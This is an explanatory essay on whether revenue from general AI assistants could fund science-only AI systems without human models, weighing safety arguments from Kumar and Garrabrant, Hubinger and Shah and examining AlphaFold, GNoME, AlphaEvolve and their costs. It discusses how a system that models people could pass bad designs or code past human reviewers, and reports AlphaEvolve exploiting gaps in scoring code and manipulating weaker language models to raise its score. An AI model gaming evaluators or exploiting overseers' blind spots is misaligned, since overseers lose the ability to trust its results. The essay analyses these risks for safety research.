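# Paying for restricted science AI with revenue from general assistants

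## What is a restricted science system, and why might an assistant business pay for one?

A restricted science system is an AI that its developers intend to work only on scientific or engineering problems and to hold no models of people. It might predict the shape of a protein or search for a better battery material, but it would have no basis for guessing what its operators believe or what would persuade them. A general assistant, by contrast, is a model such as Google's Gemini that learns largely from human text and that companies sell to people and firms for many uses.

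Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, favour restricted systems because they expect them to be easier to check and less able to deceive people. The restriction also limits what a developer can sell. A hybrid developer, which builds both restricted systems and general assistants, could use revenue from its assistant to pay for the restricted systems. Google DeepMind is the main example. Alongside the Gemini models, it has built AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), GNoME (which predicts stable crystals) and AlphaEvolve (which searches for better algorithms).

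### Why avoid models of people?

A human model is anything inside an AI system that lets it predict or imitate what people think, want or do. General assistants acquire human models without anyone adding them on purpose, because developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, and much of that text is about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A language model must represent what each of them believes and intends to continue the story well.

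Many proposals for making AI safe rely on human models, because they have the system learn what people want from their approval or behaviour. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that don't use them. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as giving approval. Human models capture the procedures, so a system that optimises hard for approval can drift away from what people want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

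Their central argument concerns audits. Suppose that engineers ask a powerful system to design a mass transit network for a new city. Because they are unsure the system is safe, they first run it on made-up cities and inspect the results. The designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. Whether this should reassure the engineers depends on how a bad design could pass inspection. If the system has knowledge of transit but none of people, a bad design can pass only by luck. If it also has a model of the engineers, it can find designs that exploit their blind spots as it searches for ones they will approve.

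In a hypothetical example, two systems each produce 100 designs, 50 good and 50 bad, and inspectors pass every good one. The first system has no human model, and 5 of its bad designs happen to look good. The inspectors pass 55 designs, so an approved design has a 50/55 chance of being good, about 91%. The second system has a human model, and 40 of its bad designs look good. The inspectors pass 90, so the chance drops to 50/90, about 56%, which is little better than the 50% chance without inspection. In general, the odds that an approved design is good equal the odds before inspection multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for good designs to the pass rate for bad ones. That ratio is 10 without the human model and 1.25 with it.

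A system that understands people may design better networks, because passengers are people, and this could defeat the argument. By the same arithmetic, it would have to produce eight good designs for every bad one before inspection to make its approved designs as trustworthy as the other system's.

Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. They compare the system to a student who has studied past tests instead of the material, so that a high score is weaker evidence of knowledge. They concede that avoiding human models does not make an audit fully independent, because engineers who reject an odd design, debug the system and try again are selecting, over many rounds, for designs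 that get past them. But they expect this pressure to do less damage than pressure within the system's own search, because it acts from outside and less often.

Other arguments concern mistakes in building the system. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write. They argue that a system that can predict which loopholes its operators will overlook needs only a small fault to start using them. A fault can also make a system use its knowledge of human values against the people who hold them. In a mild case at OpenAI in 2019, a bug reversed the sign of the reward for a language model that was learning from human ratings. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The same bug in a puzzle solver would only make it bad at puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant also raise more speculative worries,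 including that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Garrabrant later gave most weight to whether an overseer could tell from a system's internal workings what it was doing. With perhaps twenty years of research, people might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans, but distinguishing honest from manipulative reasoning about humans looked hopeless by comparison. On this view, a restricted system is valuable because it gives the overseer an easier distinction to check.

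### What the restriction gives up

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that a developer who avoids human models also gives up human oversight of the system's thinking. A developer can train a system on results alone, such as whether a proof is valid or a simulated bridge stands, and these rewards can carry very little information about people. But the developer can also have people judge the steps by which the system reached its result, so that training favours sound reasoning and discourages anything that looks like scheming. Shah expects this kind of feedback to add a good deal of safety. It also teaches the system about people, because the system learns what satisfies its overseers, so a strict ban on human models rules it out. The system then has to develop its own way of reasoning through something like evolution, and its makers may find that reasoning alien.

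Garrabrant accepted that this was a real drawback and held that the two risks differ in kind, since one comes from reasoning that nobody shaped and the other from reasoning that nobody can show to be free of manipulation. Garrabrant and Shah disagree mostly about how well oversight will work. Garrabrant was pessimistic and so wanted some researchers to work on the neglected alternative. Shah thought the overseen route was far more likely to succeed and would not have moved resources away from it. Shah agreed that developers would do well to push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Shah also thought a restricted system would be the safer choice if its abilities were somewhat beyond human level, but frightening if they were far beyond it. At that higher level, a system with its own goals could gain from acquiring resources, so it would have reason to study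 the people who control those resources, and it could learn quickly.

The other drawback of a restricted system is that it is less useful, and critics and proponents largely agree on this. Users want very few of the things a system could do, and each bit of information about their wishes halves the possibilities. A system that can take in only a few such bits will often do something nobody asked for. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human preferences are the most obvious source of this information, and that without them somebody has to turn a vague wish into an exact specification by hand. They also concede that a system can end up modelling humans without anyone noticing, because even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. They still want developers to decide early whether to model humans, because they think it is worth doing very well or not at all.

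### Hubinger's "STEM AI"

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, developed the idea into a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what happens inside a neural network) to make sure that the model considers nothing outside those problems. Hubinger judged STEM AI by the same four criteria as the other proposals.

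A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a model that fully pursued it. Hubinger thought that STEM AI's objective probably is not, because the best possible solver of scientific problems would have instrumental goals that put it in conflict with humans, whatever the problems were. He did not think this ruled out STEM AI, because developers might still prevent such behaviour from arising in practice, and that could be considerably easier if the system does not model humans.

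Whether they would succeed is a question of inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective it was trained on. He concluded that nobody quite knows what to do. The sandbox alone is not enough, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that consider more. Developers could try to rule out all optimisation inside the model, or permit only "myopic" optimisation, which scores an output against a fixed standard without regard to its consequences in the world.

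Training competitiveness means that a team with a lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. Hubinger left open whether a science system would meet this condition, because that depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He was writing when GPT-2 was a current language model, so the comparison has changed a lot since.

Hubinger saw performance competitiveness, or whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for, as one of the biggest sticking points. Confining the system to science could "massively limit" its uses. Yet he also thought that problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Both can be true, and the difference matters for funding because a cure for a major illness may be worth more to the world than any chatbot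 and still bring its developer less money, later, and with less certainty.

Hubinger also raised an objection that applies only to STEM AI among the 11 proposals. Because its safety comes from never considering humans, it cannot help align other AI systems with human wishes. It would advance technology, including the technology for building more AI, without improving the understanding of alignment. Hubinger suggested using the system for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain, but called the prospects quite unclear. The objection applies differently to a hybrid developer, which already has general assistants that can work on alignment. But a better chip or training algorithm would also speed up its development of those assistants.

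### Restriction by training and restriction by use

Hubinger's proposal is a case of restriction by training, in which nothing in the system's training teaches it about people. A program that learns the board game Go entirely by playing against itself is one of the clearest examples. Under restriction by use, the developer gives only scientific tasks to a model that may know a great deal about people.

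The arguments above support the two kinds of restriction to very different degrees. A model restricted only by use still contains whatever it learned about human weaknesses, so the concerns about manipulation and bugs apply to it almost in full. The strength of the audit argument depends on who or what judges the results. A human model can help a bad answer get past human experts, but knowing what people find convincing doesn't help it pass a proof checker or a physical simulation, so restriction by use is less of a disadvantage there. Kumar and Garrabrant note that some existing safety methods might work without human models if an independent algorithm replaced the human judge.

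Restriction by training should also be harder to undo. A company can lift a restriction by use overnight by giving the same model a different task. To undo a restriction by training, somebody has to teach the system about people, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The best evidence on how much protection this gives comes from biology. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite an experiment in which a model trained on data filtered to remove text about biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. They caution that nobody yet understands which capabilities filtering works for. Human models look like a hard case, because text about pathogens is a small and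 fairly recognisable part of what people write, whereas traces of how people think run through nearly all of it, including scientific papers.

Some designs with "science" in their names belong to neither group. One is "Scientist AI", from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It learns from human text but aims to explain that text rather than imitate the people who wrote it. To explain why somebody made a claim, a system needs a model of that person. The safety case for Scientist AI depends on the system having no stake in the consequences of its answers, not on its being ignorant of people.

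### What a hybrid developer can share

A hybrid developer can keep its two kinds of system almost entirely apart or merge them completely. From the least sharing to the most, it can share:

1. Money. The assistant's revenue pays the science team's bills, and no knowledge of people travels with it.
2. Staff. Researchers move between the projects and bring their methods with them.
3. Chips. Both kinds of system train and run on the same machines.
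4. Code and data. The science team reuses the assistant team's training software, and perhaps its data. Software holds little about people, but data can hold a lot, above all when engineers train the science system on the assistant's own outputs, a practice known as distillation.
5. Starting weights. A network's weights are the numbers that it learns in training, and they hold what it knows. The science team starts from the assistant's weights and fine-tunes them on scientific material, so the system begins with the assistant's human models inside it.
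6. The finished model. The science system is the assistant itself, with a scientific task and some tools around it, and only restriction by use remains.

The savings probably grow down the list, since training a large model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. The risk to the restriction grows too, so safety researchers tend to object to sharing the same items that companies have the most reason to share.

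The funding idea arises because most of what customers pay AI developers for involves people, such as writing letters, answering complaints, teaching, selling and advising. Even a programmer's assistant has to work out what the programmer meant. A restricted science system can do almost none of this, which is the practical side of Hubinger's doubt about performance. Revenue from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, has grown by over 400% in a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company with such revenue could own a restricted system without giving up the more lucrative one by using a cross-subsidy, in which one product's income covers part of the cost another adds to the firm. The company would still build the assistant, which models humans, so the arrangement can make the science system safer but does nothing about the assistant's risks.

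It can achieve even that only if the assistant earns enough to pay for restricted science systems and keeps earning it. The restriction must also hold despite everything else the two kinds of system come to share.

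## How restricted are AlphaFold, GNoME and AlphaEvolve?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and GNoME contain no models of humans, but its AlphaEvolve does because it uses Gemini. The difference comes from the data each network was trained on.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the structures of around 100,000 proteins had been solved, out of billions of known sequences. The paper's system, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids.

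AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and an alignment of related proteins' sequences, in which matching positions share a column. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to compensate, so positions that change together across the related proteins are probably close together. If biologists have already determined the structure of a similar protein, AlphaFold can use that too. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

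The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and 48 successive blocks pass information between the two. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network revises each pair's entry using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to. A second stage starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves and rotates them into place. The network then repeats the whole process with its result as an extra input. It outputs the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, along with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

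AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of its examples from the predictions and a quarter from the archive. This is distillation, but the predictions came from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which had learned no more about people than the new one.

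Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold partly with an exercise from language research, but without using text. BERT, an early Google language model, learned by filling in words that its developers had hidden in a text. AlphaFold fills in hidden amino acids in the alignment in much the same way.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a 2020 blind test of predicting protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet released. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

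*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to complexes in which proteins bind DNA, RNA, ions or small molecules such as drugs. The inputs are again sequences, plus a chemical notation for the small molecules, and the output is again atomic coordinates. AlphaFold 3 generates these coordinates by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to the true atomic positions and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

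Diffusion tends to give a plausible but false structure to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. To counter this, the team used more distillation, adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data. That older model represents such stretches as long loose loops, and the new network learned to do the same. On a benchmark of 428 proteins bound to small molecules, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed traditional docking programs, even though those programs used information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 didn't. On RNA, it did worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

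AlphaFold 2 is older than Gemini, and neither it nor AlphaFold 3 takes text, weights or outputs from a language model. Both share a general technique with Gemini called attention, which lets a network weigh each part of its input against the others and first proved effective in language processing. AlphaFold 2 was also trained on Google's TPU chips, as Gemini is.

The Protein Data Bank is still a human product, because it holds the proteins that biologists chose to study, under the conditions in which they managed to study them. Jumper and colleagues note that AlphaFold predicts the structure most likely to appear there. A statistician might learn something about laboratory habits from AlphaFold, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it what a person believes or wants.

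In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) ran AlphaFold on almost every human protein, at a time when experiments covered only 17% of the amino acids in them. The results could help somebody design a drug, or conceivably a poison, but the arguments against human models concern knowledge of human minds rather than bodies.

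### GNoME

GNoME's networks perform a smaller task than AlphaFold's. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) searched for stable inorganic crystals, meaning those for which no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. If such a mixture exists, the crystal tends to break down into it. Chemists picture stable compounds as points on a boundary called the convex hull, with unstable ones above it.

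In GNoME, ordinary programs generate candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones. This gave the team over a billion candidates. A neural network takes each candidate as a graph, with atoms as points and links between neighbouring atoms, and outputs a single number, the crystal's predicted energy. A second set of networks works from the chemical formula alone. If a formula looks promising, a program tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms. The researchers then checked the best candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to approximate the quantum mechanics of electrons.

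The first networks were trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database. After each round of DFT checks, the team retrained the networks on the results and searched again. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for networks given full structures, and from under 3% to 33% for networks given only formulas.

Nothing in this loop comes from Gemini or from human prose, and a network that turns a graph of atoms into one number has no obvious place to store a model of a person. Merchant and colleagues found that accuracy improved as a power law with the amount of training data, as it does in language models. They point out that materials scientists can keep producing data by calculation, unlike people who train on text. So a developer who gives up human text need not run short of training data, at least in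 fields with good simulations.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to known ones. Some of these were unstable relative to other new structures, so only 381,000 remained on the hull after the team redrew it. Researchers had previously known of 48,000 stable crystals, and Merchant and colleagues described the result as an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials "known to humanity".

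### The dispute over GNoME's crystals

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, disputed that description. The two chemists examined part of GNoME's output and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

Cheetham and Seshadri pointed out that more than 18,000 of the database's 384,870 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. About 23,500 more contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up nearly 11% of the database. The two critics also objected that no one had shown the compounds to be useful, which they require before calling a compound a material. The paper's few examples of useful compounds were lithium conductors for batteries, and the critics thought their chemistry would usually make them too unstable for that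 purpose.

Their main objection is that DFT calculates energies at absolute zero and so favours perfectly regular arrangements of atoms. At the temperatures where chemists make most crystals, similar atoms mix at random. One GNoME entry puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two ions have the same charge and almost the same size. If they mix, the compound has the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

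False ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, so it changes how often each symmetry type appears in a database. About a third of GNoME's entries belong to its four most common symmetry types, all of which lack a centre of symmetry. In the standard database of known inorganic crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of entries. Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten GNoME entries at random and matched every one to a known structure.

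Merchant and colleagues had already addressed part of this with their own checks. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. Of 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project added after GNoME's starting snapshot, 2,202 were in GNoME's database, and 91% of those matched in structure. When the team recalculated energies with a more accurate form of DFT, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out stable.

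These checks make the predictions more credible, and the critics partly agree, calling the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound. The checks are much weaker evidence that the crystals are new or useful. The 736 matches are about 0.2% of the new stable crystals, and a better calculation at absolute zero still ignores how atoms mix at higher temperatures. It seems fairest to treat the 381,000 crystals as candidates for laboratory testing.

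How these flaws were found also matters to the safety argument. GNoME's search ran for six rounds against one kind of test, and many of its results were cases where the test was unreliable. But the networks had no information about chemists, so the search couldn't favour errors that chemists would miss. Two experienced people found the pattern by counting symmetry types and examining a small sample closely. This is what we would expect from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits, although one case is weak evidence for it.

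### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, built it for problems where a computer can score an answer automatically. The user supplies the scoring code, or evaluator, and a first program that runs but need not be any good. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
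2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions in ordinary language. The user can add equations or whole research papers.
3. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the parent's code. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, and the evaluator runs the new program and scores it. The user can set easy tests first, so that weak programs never reach the expensive ones.
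5. The new program goes into the database with its score. The best programs seed later rounds, though the database also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computing in AI and graphics. The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that took fewer multiplications and also worked on blocks within larger matrices.

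AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program that searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and it improved that program. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications that version reached. Gemini's proposals changed how the program chose its starting values, when it added noise and how it steered values towards whole and half numbers, which make a method exact. The search eventually produced a method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

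Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five such levels, so the number of multiplications falls to (48/49)^5 of what it was, a drop of about 10%. For n × n matrices, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the growth in work as roughly n^2.792. With Strassen's method it is about n^2.807.

Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that any method could approach. They have long known of methods with much lower exponents, but these are too cumbersome to use. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reduced the upper bound on ω to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve again designed a better optimisation algorithm, this time for a problem that earlier theorists had set up. The reduction is small, but so were most of the others, since the bound was already 2.376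 in 1990. The paper suggests that a much larger improvement would need new mathematical ideas.

AlphaEvolve also works on a wide range of other problems. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and setting one up usually took them a few hours at most. Other researchers have since applied it to practical code, as in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing on data that stays encrypted.

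AlphaEvolve relies partly on Gemini's familiarity with human language. Users describe their problem in plain words, which helps the model understand what they intend, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve. Users can also give it hints, which AlphaFold and GNoME have no way to take. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice almost always improved the results. In one experiment they asked for a small set of points with a certain geometric property, and AlphaEvolve got stuck on sets that were too large. When they told it what size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, it immediately began to find much better sets.

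### Restriction by training or by use

AlphaFold and GNoME are clear cases of restriction by training. They are limited by their architecture as well as their data, because neither has an input or output for text. To turn AlphaFold into a chatbot, an engineer would have to build most of the chatbot before fine-tuning could help.

AlphaEvolve is restricted only in how it is used. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the discovery happens entirely while ready-made language models are running, with no training on the problem. AlphaEvolve and Gemini therefore share the finished model, including whatever it learned about people from human text. Information may also come to flow from AlphaEvolve to Gemini. Novikov and colleagues call distilling AlphaEvolve's improved performance into later Gemini models a natural next step, and one of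 AlphaEvolve's programs has already sped up Gemini's training.

DeepMind built earlier systems of this kind that contained less about people. AlphaTensor, which also searched for ways to multiply matrices, was based on the company's game-playing programs and used no language model. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor, used small language models trained only on code. Code includes comments and names that people wrote, so the restriction was imperfect, but it was much tighter than Gemini's. Each step from AlphaTensor to FunSearch to AlphaEvolve brought in more human text and widened the range of problems the system could work on.

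It is less clear how much the human text contributed. In Novikov and colleagues' tests on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model. But a larger model knows more about both programming and people, so the test doesn't show which knowledge helped. Models other than Gemini can also be the proposer. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. A developer who wanted a proposer with less knowledge of people could use one in the same loop and measure any loss in performance.

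DeepMind did not build any of the three to satisfy the safety proposal. AlphaFold lacks models of humans because its task needed protein data. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the CASP test, says the company picked protein folding because it could show success or failure "in a clean way". Merchant and colleagues built GNoME to make the search for crystals more efficient. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presents the system as an agent for "general-purpose" algorithm discovery, which is nearly the opposite of a restriction.

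Because the restriction was a by-product, these systems are only a partial test of Hubinger's STEM AI. Jumper and colleagues looked inside AlphaFold by reading out a provisional structure after each of its 48 blocks, but their aim was to learn how the prediction takes shape, not to run the safety check that Hubinger wanted. More importantly, Hubinger had in mind a powerful system that could solve scientific problems in general. AlphaFold and GNoME show that a system can do valuable science without human text, but they are weak evidence that a broad and powerful system could. AlphaEvolve, the broadest of the three DeepMind systems, runs on Gemini, which is trained on human text.

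### Is a fixed evaluator restriction enough?

A defender of AlphaEvolve could reply that it doesn't matter what Gemini knows. The evaluator, usually ordinary code, decides which programs survive, and persuasive language won't raise a program's score. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, made the related point in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that a good evaluator makes even a language model's hallucinations useful, because it separates the brilliant ones from the rest.

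This reply is convincing for the mathematical results, because anyone can check that the 48 products give the right answer when multiplied out, or that 593 spheres fit without overlapping.

The reply gets weaker when the evaluator measures something slightly different from what its author wanted. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited gaps in the scoring code. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, the search could find functions that were positive only at those points. In another case, they scored programs for tiling an n × n grid only on perfect-square values of n. AlphaEvolve solved the problem for all perfect squares but performed erratically on other sizes.

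None of this requires a model of humans, and GNoME's search had the same problem. But somebody has to notice the gap and close it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months adjusting their problems and scores in response to what AlphaEvolve produced. So the evaluator is fixed within a run, but people change it between runs based on how they judge the results, and a persuasive but bad result could get through. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this slow, outside pressure the lesser danger, and these studies contain no evidence against that view.

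A more serious problem arises when the evaluator includes something that can be persuaded. In an artificial experiment, Georgiev and colleagues cast cheap language models as characters in a logic puzzle. AlphaEvolve found the correct strategy, then raised its score further by manipulating characters that kept answering wrongly. The targets were weak models, not people, but the experiment shows that a proposer's skill at manipulation can raise its score when manipulation is rewarded. AlphaEvolve also lets users add a language model's grades for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that people could serve as evaluators too, although DeepMind had not tried it and most of its evaluators were programs.

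A program that wins in AlphaEvolve may also do things its evaluator doesn't check. This isn't a concern when the output is a set of spheres, but when it is hundreds of lines of code that a company will run, the evaluator measures how well the code performs and may miss a side effect. Selecting for high scores doesn't favor harmful side effects, but if a future Gemini had aims of its own, it could propose code that scores well and also serves those aims, and a fixed evaluator would not reject it. The remaining safeguard is human review. DeepMind's engineers did confirm AlphaEvolve's changes to a chip circuit and to low-level code for running AI models, but Gemini has a model of people, which might help it get such code past human reviewers. There is no sign that Gemini has done anything of the kind in AlphaEvolve, though AlphaFold's safety doesn't depend on that staying true.

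Finally, DeepMind no longer writes all the evaluators. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced AlphaEvolve's release to outside customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users supply their own starting code and measures of success. The method needs a score, but the score need not concern science. A retailer could write an evaluator that rates pricing and advertising rules by how much simulated shoppers spend, and the same loop that found the 48 multiplications would then search for ways to influence people.

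## What does it cost to build and run a restricted science system?

A system as narrow as AlphaFold is cheap to train. AlphaFold 2's final training run would have cost about $34,000 at the prices Google charged outside customers. The people who designed it and the laboratories that produced its data cost far more.

### The final training run

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of the TPU v3, a generation of Google's own AI chips. The first stage took about a week, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein took about four more days. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* gives a price of $32 an hour for 32 of these cores, or $1 per core-hour. The sum is then:

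128 cores × 24 hours × 11 days = 33,792 core-hours, or about $34,000.

Customers who committed to three years paid 55% less, which would reduce the price of the run to about $15,000. Google presumably charges more than its chips cost to run, so DeepMind's own cost may have been even lower.

The whole system required training six networks. The team first trained one to predict extra structures for the training data, and then trained five final networks from different random starting points. AlphaFold runs all five and keeps the prediction with the highest estimated reliability. If each of the six networks took the full 11 days, training them all would have cost about $203,000.

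Reproducing a system costs an outside group about as much as a single training run. *FastFold* (2022), which presents faster software for training AlphaFold, estimates that training OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, takes 25,774 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. The faster software takes 20,738 hours. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, a list of reduced rates for flexible customers, starts at $2 an hour for an A100, so the two runs would cost about $52,000 and $41,000.

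The AlphaFold 3 methods section by Abramson and colleagues lists three stages of training but no chip count or duration, so an open reproduction is an easier guide to cost. *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting how strongly molecules bind, reports that a preview version of one such reproduction, OpenFold3, took 14 days to train on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 86,016 chip-hours, or about $412,000 at Google Cloud's rate of $4.79 per chip-hour. *STORM* also estimates the computing used to train Boltz-2, a similar open model, by assuming that it is proportional to the number of training structures. Boltz-2 learned from 5 million structures and OpenFold3 from 13 million, which suggests about $158,000 for Boltz-2, though the paper offers its estimate only as an order of magnitude.

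### Experiments and staff

These figures cover only the training runs that worked, but developers also pay for the ones that didn't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, studied three developers of general models and found that final training runs used less than half of each developer's research computing. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how much computing went into experiments for AlphaFold 2, but if they used 20 times as much as the final run, they would have added almost $700,000 to the cost.

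A team can stop many experiments early. OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of training, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. A team can therefore reject many bad designs for a few thousand dollars or less.

Salaries are a much larger cost. The first AlphaFold won the CASP test in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 won it in 2020. If 20 people worked on the project for those two years, and each cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $20 million, almost 600 times the price of the final run. These are assumptions, not DeepMind's figures, but even half as many people at half the cost each would come to $5 million, almost 150 times the price of the run.

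Academic researchers had a similar staffing problem. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who later co-founded OpenFold, pointed out after the 2018 contest that academics in the field had lost to DeepMind despite outnumbering its team by about ten to one. He thought the usual academic laboratory, with one senior scientist and a handful of graduate students, was too small for the problem. OpenFold now uses money from drug companies to hire full-time software engineers.

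OpenFold also had the advantage of copying a design that worked. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that AlphaFold 2 was such a "marvel of engineering" that his team largely reproduced it on the first training run. OpenFold's cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing a new design. A developer that wants a restricted system for a new problem has to pay people to look for a design, and they may not find one.

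### Data from laboratories

DeepMind paid nothing for AlphaFold's most expensive input, the structures in the Protein Data Bank. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* puts the cost of determining one structure at about $70,000, even with methods designed for speed. It also estimates that repeating the work for the almost 90,000 structures then in the archive would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. A later paper, *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, conservatively estimates the replacement cost at more than $13 billion, which is about 385,000 times the cost of AlphaFold 2's final run.

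Taxpayers in many countries paid most of this, mainly through grants to the university and government laboratories that solved the structures. Charities and companies paid for some of the rest. Keeping a structure in the archive permanently costs about 1% of what it cost to determine, according to *Structural biology data archiving*. A partnership of American, European and Japanese organisations runs the archive. The United States funds the American member, according to *Protein Data Bank*.

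Because the archive is free, it helps a university as much as it helps Google. A cross-subsidy matters more in fields without one. If a new system needed 10,000 measurements at $7,000 each, a tenth of the cost of determining a protein structure, the data would cost $70 million.

Some useful data already exists but isn't for sale. Drug companies have determined hundreds of thousands of protein structures that they keep private. Apheris, a member of the OpenFold project, is building a version of OpenFold3 trained on such data, but only companies that contribute data will be able to use it.

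### Data from computers

Developers can also generate training data by computer, and for OpenFold3 this cost far more than the final training run. The project's business manager told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi put the cost of the dataset alone at about $15 million. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, along with many more alignments of related proteins than before, and OpenFold had to recreate both.

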